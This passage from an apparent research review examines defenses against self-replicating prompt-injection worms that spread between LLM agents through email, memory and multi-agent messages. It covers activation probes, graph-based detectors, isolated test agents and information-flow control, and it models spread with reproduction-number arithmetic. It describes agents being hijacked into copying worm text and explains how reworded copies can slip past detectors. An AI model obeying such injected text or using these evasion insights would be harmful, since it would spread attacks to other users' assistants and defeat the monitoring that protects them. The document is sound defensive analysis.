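Zha and Wang tested the defense on one of the three frameworks, where it blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated. They report that agents could still read files, update their memory and send authorized messages. They don't say how many trials they ran, how much the checks slowed the agents down or how often the software blocked a harmless action.

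Rewording does not affect the labels, because everything a contaminated model writes stays tainted. However, the labels also cover harmless text. An email assistant constantly reads outside messages, and sending a reply counts as a high-risk action. If the software applied the rule strictly, the assistant could draft replies, but a person would have to approve each one before it was sent. This would change little for an assistant that already works this way, but it would defeat the main purpose of one that sends mail by itself.

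### Reading the model's activations

A language model processes its input in a series of blocks, each passing its results to the next. These intermediate results, called activations, might show that the model is reacting to worm text before it writes any of its reply.

Marinelli recorded the activations of Falcon3 while it read a Morris II worm text. They stayed nearly flat in most of the model but had strong peaks in the last block, which seemed to coincide with the words that described the harmful task. An ordinary email produced a clearly different pattern in that block. He suggests that a detector could use this signal.

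The result comes from one model and a comparison with one harmless email, and Marinelli gives no recall or false-alarm rate. The worm text also had unusual formatting and a role-play instruction. Those features may have caused the peaks in the last block, so a harmless email that shared them might produce similar peaks. Marinelli didn't test reworded copies.

The probes of Yu, Xing and colleagues, which still worked when content and format changed, give better evidence on that point. But they only identify instructions. To detect replication, a probe would have to distinguish a model that is about to pass the instruction on from one that is about to ignore it.

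Reading activations adds little computation because the model produces them anyway. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models do not have. The operator also has to train a separate probe for each model, and possibly retrain it after an update.

### Using the graph of messages

In a system of several agents, a detector can use information about who sends messages to whom. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents each agent as a point in a graph and each line of communication as a link. An embedding algorithm turns the agents' statements and messages into vectors. A graph neural network then updates each agent's vector with information from the agents that write to it, and estimates the probability that the agent is under attack. If the probability is high, the software cuts the agent's outgoing links before the next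 round.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on labelled conversations between agents based on GPT-4o mini. During tool attacks on a chain of such agents, the share that gave wrong or malicious responses rose from 3.1% to 36.5% in three rounds without a defense, but was 3.0% with G-Safeguard. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger groups. With 80 agents, it reduced this share after three rounds from 22.8% to 2.2%.

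The method worked better with some models than with others. For tool attacks on agents based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of misbehaving agents was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four arrangements the researchers tested. In the chain, it was 29.2% with G-Safeguard and 20.8% without it.

Cutting off the original attacker may also come too late. Zhou and colleagues distinguish attackers from infected agents, which started out harmless and now repeat what the attackers told them. When a defense dealt only with the attackers, the infected agents kept spreading the attack. Their defense, INFA-Guard, therefore estimates separately how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to be infected. An infection must come from a neighbour, so INFA-Guard reconsiders any agent it has labelled infected if all of that agent's neighbours appear healthy. It replaces attackers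 with copies of a healthy agent and has a language model clean up the replies of infected ones.

In groups of GPT-4o mini agents with random links, INFA-Guard reduced the share of misbehaving agents in tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1%, compared with 13.1% for G-Safeguard. It increased input tokens by only 7.2% and output tokens by 9.3%. Zhou and colleagues write that it had the lowest attack rate in every scenario, but in their own table, another defense reduced tool attacks on Qwen3-235B to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard. INFA-Guard also needs labelled training data and has to observe at least one round of messages before it can act.

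Other graph detectors are trained only on harmless conversations. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes XG-Guard, which represents the theme of a conversation as a vector and flags agents whose messages are far from it. This should catch a worm whose text is unrelated to the conversation, even after rewording, but might miss one whose text fits the theme.

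Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, try to stop a harmful message before its recipient reads it. Their software adds the message to a model of the graph and uses a graph neural network to estimate how its influence would spread. A second network, trained on harmless conversations, tries to reconstruct the resulting vectors. It should do this badly when the message has an unusual effect. SAIGuard flags the message if the reconstruction error for any agent, or for the whole system, exceeds

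threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The threshold uses the median error in harmless conversations and the MAD (median absolute deviation), which is the median distance of those errors from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. A few extreme values affect this threshold less than they would affect a threshold based on the mean.

Shi and colleagues compared their method with the earlier ones on four kinds of attack. These are the average attack success rates over four arrangements of agents:

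| Defense | Prompt injection | Tool attack | Poisoned memory | Altered messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4% | 18.1% | 39.7% | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| XG-Guard | 9.1% | 17.5% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| SAIGuard | 8.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

SAIGuard's advantage is mostly against poisoned memory and tool attacks, and it is barely better than XG-Guard against prompt injection. Agents protected by SAIGuard also completed more of their tasks, with an average accuracy of 89.8%, compared with 80.1% with XG-Guard and 63.8% without a defense.

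For poisoned memory, SAIGuard had a recall of 99.0%, and 98.4% of its alerts were correct. Without the simulated spread, the figures were 96.7% and 95.2%, so the detector could recognize most of these attacks without predicting how they would spread. The share of correct alerts would be lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer. The test had eight agents and three attacks. If three in eight of the tested messages were therefore attacks, which is only a guess, the false-alarm rate was about 1%. At that rate, with one attack in 1,000 messages, about 9% of alerts would be correct.

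SAIGuard discards an altered message and asks the sender to write it again. This makes sense if somebody changed the message in transit. In a worm outbreak, however, the sender is infected and may produce another copy of the worm.

PropGuard repairs a system after an attack has spread. Its graph represents each agent separately at every round, so it also shows the order of events. A small network marks suspicious responses, and a language model trained for the task follows the graph's links from those responses to find other affected steps. After locating the source, PropGuard removes the malicious text and reruns the later steps. Yan and colleagues report that, in a chain of agents, this reduced the success rate of tool attacks from 44.0% to 6.3% and of memory poisoning from 29.3% to 6.7%.

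All of these tests used false answers, malicious tool instructions or similar attacks, not self-replicating prompts. Zhou and colleagues also count an agent as infected when its response changes from acceptable to wrong or malicious, so an agent that answers correctly but adds a copy of the worm text could count as healthy, like the carriers without symptoms in *AgentWorm*.

Rewording should affect graph detectors less than overlap detectors because graph detectors work with vectors, but these tests did not measure the effect separately. Graph detectors also need to see the messages between all the agents. A company can arrange this for agents it runs itself, but nobody sees all the messages between email assistants in different companies. SAIGuard processes only text, so it would miss a worm that travels as an image.

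### Trying a message on an isolated agent

The most direct way to test whether a reply carries a working worm is to let another agent read it. Xiao did this with the two later agents in each chain, but only to measure functional copies afterward. None of the defenses described here uses such a test on live messages. SAIGuard predicts a message's influence without running the agents that would receive it. PropGuard reruns steps, but it does so to repair their results.

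A live version would hold each reply and give it, along with a harmless new task, to an agent with mock tools and no outside connection. If the agent did something the task didn't call for, or passed on instructions from the reply, the software would block the reply.

The test measures only the effect of the worm text, so the wording would not matter. An output that quotes a harmless email would pass, so the test should avoid most of DonkeyRail's false alarms. It could also catch an infected email that a user had asked the agent to forward.

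The test would miss some worms because models don't behave the same way every time. If a worm text works in 30% of runs, one trial misses it 70% of the time, and five trials all miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The isolated agent also has to resemble the real recipient. Xiao's results suggest that a test on GPT-6.1 Sol might let through replies that work on GPT-6 Luna. Other worm texts may act only when the agent has a certain tool or receives a certain kind of request.

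Harmless messages can also make an agent act. A colleague may write "please move our meeting to Thursday", and a test agent that opens the calendar is doing what the sender wanted. The software would still have to check each action against what the recipient permits. Every trial also requires at least one more model call, so five trials per email would be too slow and expensive for many assistants. An operator could reserve the trials for messages that a faster detector has flagged.

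### Restricting what untrusted text can cause

CaMeL and Fides let a model read untrusted text but limit the actions that the text can influence, without trying to recognize worms.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two language models. The first reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program, such as "find Anna's last email, extract the proposed time and put it in my calendar". The second, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the time in a fixed format. Hidden instructions in the email may cause the second model to return a wrong time, but they can't add a step to the program. The software that runs the program also records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks this record against a policy, such as one that lets private data go only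 to people who already have access to it.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. It solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, while the same kind of agent without the defense solved 84%. CaMeL also typically used nearly three times as many tokens. Its guarantee covers only what its policies forbid, and someone has to write those policies.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, which keeps a single planning model and labels data by whether they are trustworthy and who may read them. The planner can handle a tool's result through a reference without seeing the contents. If it has to read the contents, its own state takes on their labels, and the software checks those labels before any action with consequences. Costa and colleagues also tested Fides on AgentDojo, and they report in the abstract that it can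 complete a broad range of the tasks with security guarantees. The abstract gives no percentages for the protection or the loss of usefulness.

Xiao points out that both systems state permissions explicitly, whereas an overlap detector infers them from similar wording. An attacker can't get around explicit rules by rewording, because the rules depend on where data came from and where it is going.

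Neither system necessarily keeps worm text out of a reply. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the model that reads the email also writes the summary, so instructions hidden in the email can affect the summary's wording. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL does not prevent attacks that change only text without changing the flow of data. A summary containing worm text could therefore reach a permitted recipient. If that person's assistant has similar restrictions, the text can't make it send data or messages that its policies forbid, but an assistant without such restrictions could become infected.

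## How much detection is needed to stop the spread

A detector that misses some copies can still end an outbreak. Like a disease, the worm dies out if each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. The recall an operator needs therefore depends on how many others each infected agent would infect without the detector.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R. For a prompt worm, R is the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes before somebody removes the worm text from it, while nearly all other agents are still uninfected. For email assistants that use retrieval, it is roughly

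R = emails written before removal × chance that the search finds the worm text × chance that the model then writes a functional copy

Suppose an infected assistant writes 25 emails, the search finds the worm text for 20% of them, and the model then writes a functional copy 80% of the time. R is 25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4 if the user sends every draft and each copy reaches a different uninfected assistant that stores its mail. Cohen and colleagues measured one success in five emails, and at that rate R would reach 4 after 20 emails.

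The same worm text can have a very different R in another mailbox. If the search finds it only once in 500 requests, 25 emails give an R of 0.04, and the worm dies out without any detector. But if the text stays there until the assistant has written 2,500 emails, which would take about three months at 40 emails per workday, R is 4 again.

We found no study that measured R among agents in ordinary use. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that pass between agents' memories, measured it in experimental runs, and *AgentWorm* projects growth from laboratory success rates. The value of 4 used below is only an illustration.

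### What a given recall achieves

If a detector blocks a share d of functional copies, each infected agent causes R(1 − d) new infections on average. The worm dies out when this number is below 1, which requires d to exceed 1 − 1/R:

| R without a detector | Recall needed | New infections per agent at 58% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 90% | 4.2 |

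DonkeyRail's recall in Xiao's main run was 58%. At that recall, it would contain a worm with an R of 2 but only slow one with an R of 4. Without a detector, the faster worm would cause 1,024 infections (4⁵) in its fifth generation, compared with about 13 at 58% recall. Xiao's 95% interval for recall is 35% to 77%, which corresponds to between 2.6 and 0.9 new infections per infected agent for the faster worm, so we can't tell from this experiment whether DonkeyRail would contain it.

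Detection recall just above the minimum still allows sizeable clusters. At 76% recall, each infected agent causes an average of 0.96 new infections, and a single introduction leads to an average of 25 infections, including the first. At 90% recall, a single introduction leads to fewer than two on average.

The calculation also assumes that each recipient gets one copy. If an agent sends three functional copies to each of four colleagues, and the detector has a 58% chance of catching each copy, each colleague has an 80% chance (1 − 0.58³) of receiving at least one. The agent then causes 3.2 infections on average instead of 1.7, and containment requires a recall of 91%. Repeated attempts are realistic, since AgentWorm approaches a target up to three times.

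The number of infections each agent causes also varies widely around the average. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 43% of infected agents infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 62% of the infections. These figures cover only agents infected at least about 20 time steps before the runs ended, so a lack of time can't fully explain them.

Uneven spread doesn't change the average needed for containment, but it makes a single infection more likely to die out by chance. If each infected agent causes an average of 1.7 new infections, about 32% of initial infections die out under a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. A more uneven pattern, in which 37% of agents infect nobody, raises this to about 60%. An attacker can compensate by starting several infections. Even at 60%, ten separate infections would all die out only about 0.6% of the time.

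R gives the growth per generation but not how long a generation takes. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the median interval between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was ten time steps, mainly because of how often agents got a turn in the schedule. An email worm has to wait for somebody to send an email, so its generations could take days.

### Agent Smith's equation

Gu and colleagues wrote an equation for the spread of their infectious image among randomly paired questioners and answerers. Let c be the share of agents that carry the infectious image, β the probability that a carrier passes it to an uninfected partner when asking a question, and γ the probability that a carrier loses it during a round. Then

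dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term gives new infections. The chance that a questioner carries the image and its partner doesn't is c(1 − c), which is divided by two because each pair contains two agents. The second term gives recoveries.

The infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise, the share of agents carrying the image approaches 1 − 2γ/β, whatever the initial share. A carrier asks questions in half of the rounds and keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, so R = β/(2γ), and β ≤ 2γ is equivalent to R ≤ 1.

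Gu and colleagues used β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1 as default values when they plotted the equation. These values give an R of 4 and a final share of 75%. Simulations with 16,384 agents matched the formula.

Blocking a share d of the copies replaces β with β(1 − d). For a text worm with the same default values, a detector with 58% recall would reduce the final share of carriers from 75% to about 40%. Early in the outbreak, the number of carriers would double about every ten rounds instead of every 2.3. A detector whose recall is too low to end the outbreak can therefore still give an operator more time to respond.

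A defender can also meet the condition by raising γ, the rate at which infections are removed. In the Agent Smith experiment, agents lost the adversarial image when newer images pushed it out of a full album. An agent whose album holds ten images receives ten more in about 20 rounds and asks roughly ten questions in that time, so R can't be much above 10. With an album of two, the limit is about 2. Containment would then require blocking up to 90% of copies with the larger album but only 50% with the smaller one. Gu and colleagues left open how to design a practical defense that meets their condition.

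In the equation, β and γ are constants and any agent can message any other. Real agents mostly message a limited group of contacts, so a worm runs out of new targets sooner.

### Recovery in the AgentWorm projection

*AgentWorm* uses a similar model for 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. Multiplying the five contacts by the measured success rates gives 4.2 new infections per cycle for each infected agent based on Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for each one based on Kimi-K2.5. The paper calls these numbers R₀, but they cover only one cycle, and an agent that stays infected for many cycles causes far more infections.

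In the projection, infection levels off at 95–97% of agents if operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and at 37–58% if they clean 50%. Adding a detector with 58% recall to the same formulas lowers the level for Minimax from 97% to 95% at the slower cleaning rate and from 58% to 32% at the faster one. To end the outbreak, the detector would need a recall of about 99% at the slower rate and 76% at the faster one.

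The five contacts are an assumption, and the model doesn't account for an agent repeatedly meeting the same five agents. The paper concludes that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak, although in its own results the worm dies out when each agent has one contact per cycle and operators clean half of the infected agents.

### When one wording always escapes

All these calculations assume the detector is equally likely to catch every functional copy. Suppose instead that a worm circulates in two wordings, and the detector always catches the first and never the second. Of 100 functional copies, 58 have the first wording and 42 have the second, so recall is 58% and 42 agents become infected.

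If those agents keep the second wording and each infects four others, the next generation has 168 infections. If recall had stayed at 58%, there would have been only 71. The detector now catches nothing, so the worm spreads at its full rate of 4. An initial recall of 99% would only delay this, because the one surviving copy in 100 could lead to 256 infections four generations later. The attacker doesn't have to plan this, because the detector selects for wordings it misses, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

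Every later infection descends from a copy the detector missed. The spread therefore depends on s, the probability that the detector also misses a functional copy written by an agent that such a copy infected. In the long run, each infected agent causes R × s new infections, so a worm with an R of 4 dies out if s is below 25%. If s is 100%, the worm spreads at the full rate of 4. If s is 10%, the rate falls to 0.4, even if the detector caught only 58% of the first copies. Average recall can therefore overstate or understate how well a detector stops the spread.

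For an overlap detector, s is hard to guess because the score depends on how much the text changes between an agent's input and its output. If one agent rewords the worm text and the next copies that version exactly, the detector may miss the first reply and catch the second. The text would have to change a great deal at every hop, and still work, to keep escaping detection. The texts that agents copied word for word in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains would probably have a low s, while the advertisement that lost its original wording might have a higher one.

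None of the studies we found reports detector scores along a chain of infections. Xiao scored only the first reply in each chain, so where DonkeyRail missed a functional copy, nobody knows whether it would have caught the next one.

The supplementary materials for Xiao's paper include the replies and the links between them, so another researcher could score the later replies without running the models again. The estimate of s would be rough, because the detector missed only 14 functional outputs in the two runs. The chains also end after three agents, which is too soon to test whether the second reply works in two more agents.

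### Detectors on only some agents

If a share a of agents, scattered at random, use a detector with recall d, each infected agent causes R(1 − ad) new infections on average. When R is 4, ad must exceed 75% to stop the spread. A perfect detector would have to run on more than 75% of agents, and one with 90% recall on more than 83%. A detector with 58% recall wouldn't stop the spread even if every agent used it.

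Companies usually choose software for all their employees, so detectors are unlikely to be distributed randomly. If one company gives every assistant a perfect detector and another uses none, a worm can spread at nearly its full rate inside the second company, even if most assistants across the two companies have detectors.

Detectors would prevent more infections if placed on the agents that spread the worm most. If the top 20% of agents cause 62% of infections, as in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, perfect detectors on those agents would reduce an R of 4 to about 1.5. On a random 20%, they would reduce it only to 3.2. But an operator would have to identify the main spreaders in advance, and some agents in the experiment may have been main spreaders only by chance. Agents that write to many different recipients would be sensible first choices.

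The benefits of adoption also go largely to other people. A detector that checks outgoing drafts mainly protects the recipients. It doesn't stop the user's own assistant from storing the worm text, and the user has to deal with the false alarms. The user benefits directly if a blocked draft contained private data, but may not think this worth the interruptions. *AgentWorm* cites an OpenClaw operator who downgraded because approval requests took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

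### Alerts, blocking and removal

In these formulas, d is the share of functional copies that the detector stops. If the detector only warns the user, as Virtual Donkey does, d is recall multiplied by the share of flagged worm drafts that users don't send. With 90% recall and users who stop 70% of those drafts, d is 63%, and a worm with an R of 4 still causes about 1.5 new infections per infected agent. Even with perfect recall, users would have to stop more than 75% of the flagged worm drafts to end the spread, although most of the alerts would be false. Automatic blocking doesn't depend on users' attention, but it also stops quotations and templates that users asked for.

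An alert can also lead an operator to the infected agent. Suppose that the operator removes the worm text as soon as the detector catches one functional copy, before the agent sends another message. If the detector catches each copy independently with probability d, the average number of copies that escape before the first catch is at most

(1 − d)/d

If an infected agent is removed as soon as one of its copies is detected, a detector with 58% recall misses at most 0.72 copies per agent on average, which is low enough for the worm to die out. The average stays below 1 whenever recall exceeds 50%, however many messages the agent would otherwise have sent. A detector that can't contain a worm by blocking copies could therefore still contain it if every correct alert led to immediate removal of the agent.

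This would be hard in practice, because the operator would have to investigate the false alerts too and find every stored copy of the worm text. Independence is also a strong assumption, because an agent that writes only in a wording the detector misses would never trigger an alert.

### Copies that stop working

Worm text can also lose its effect as agents rewrite it. On AgentWorm's direct route, each hop succeeded 74% of the time. R already accounts for a constant failure rate like this because it counts only successful infections. The forecast changes if later copies succeed less often than earlier ones.

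Suppose R starts at 4 and falls by 10% each generation. It drops below 1 in the 14th generation, but if the population is large enough, that generation has about 18,000 infections. If a detector blocks 58% of copies throughout, each infected agent causes fewer than one new infection on average by the fifth generation, and the whole outbreak averages about 35 infections. A detector that is too weak to contain a stable worm could therefore contain one that deteriorates.

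The evidence for a steady decline is mixed. Cohen and colleagues ran a 20-hop test that counted only exact copies, and success fell late in the test. But Papadopoulos and colleagues' action texts spread at nearly constant rates.

Selection also favours versions that keep working, because a copy that fails leaves no descendants, so an average over all copies can understate how well the surviving versions spread. Long chains don't require a highly susceptible model. The deepest chain in *Share-Borne AI Virus* came from one of the less susceptible models, and the paper attributes its depth to having enough agents and enough time.
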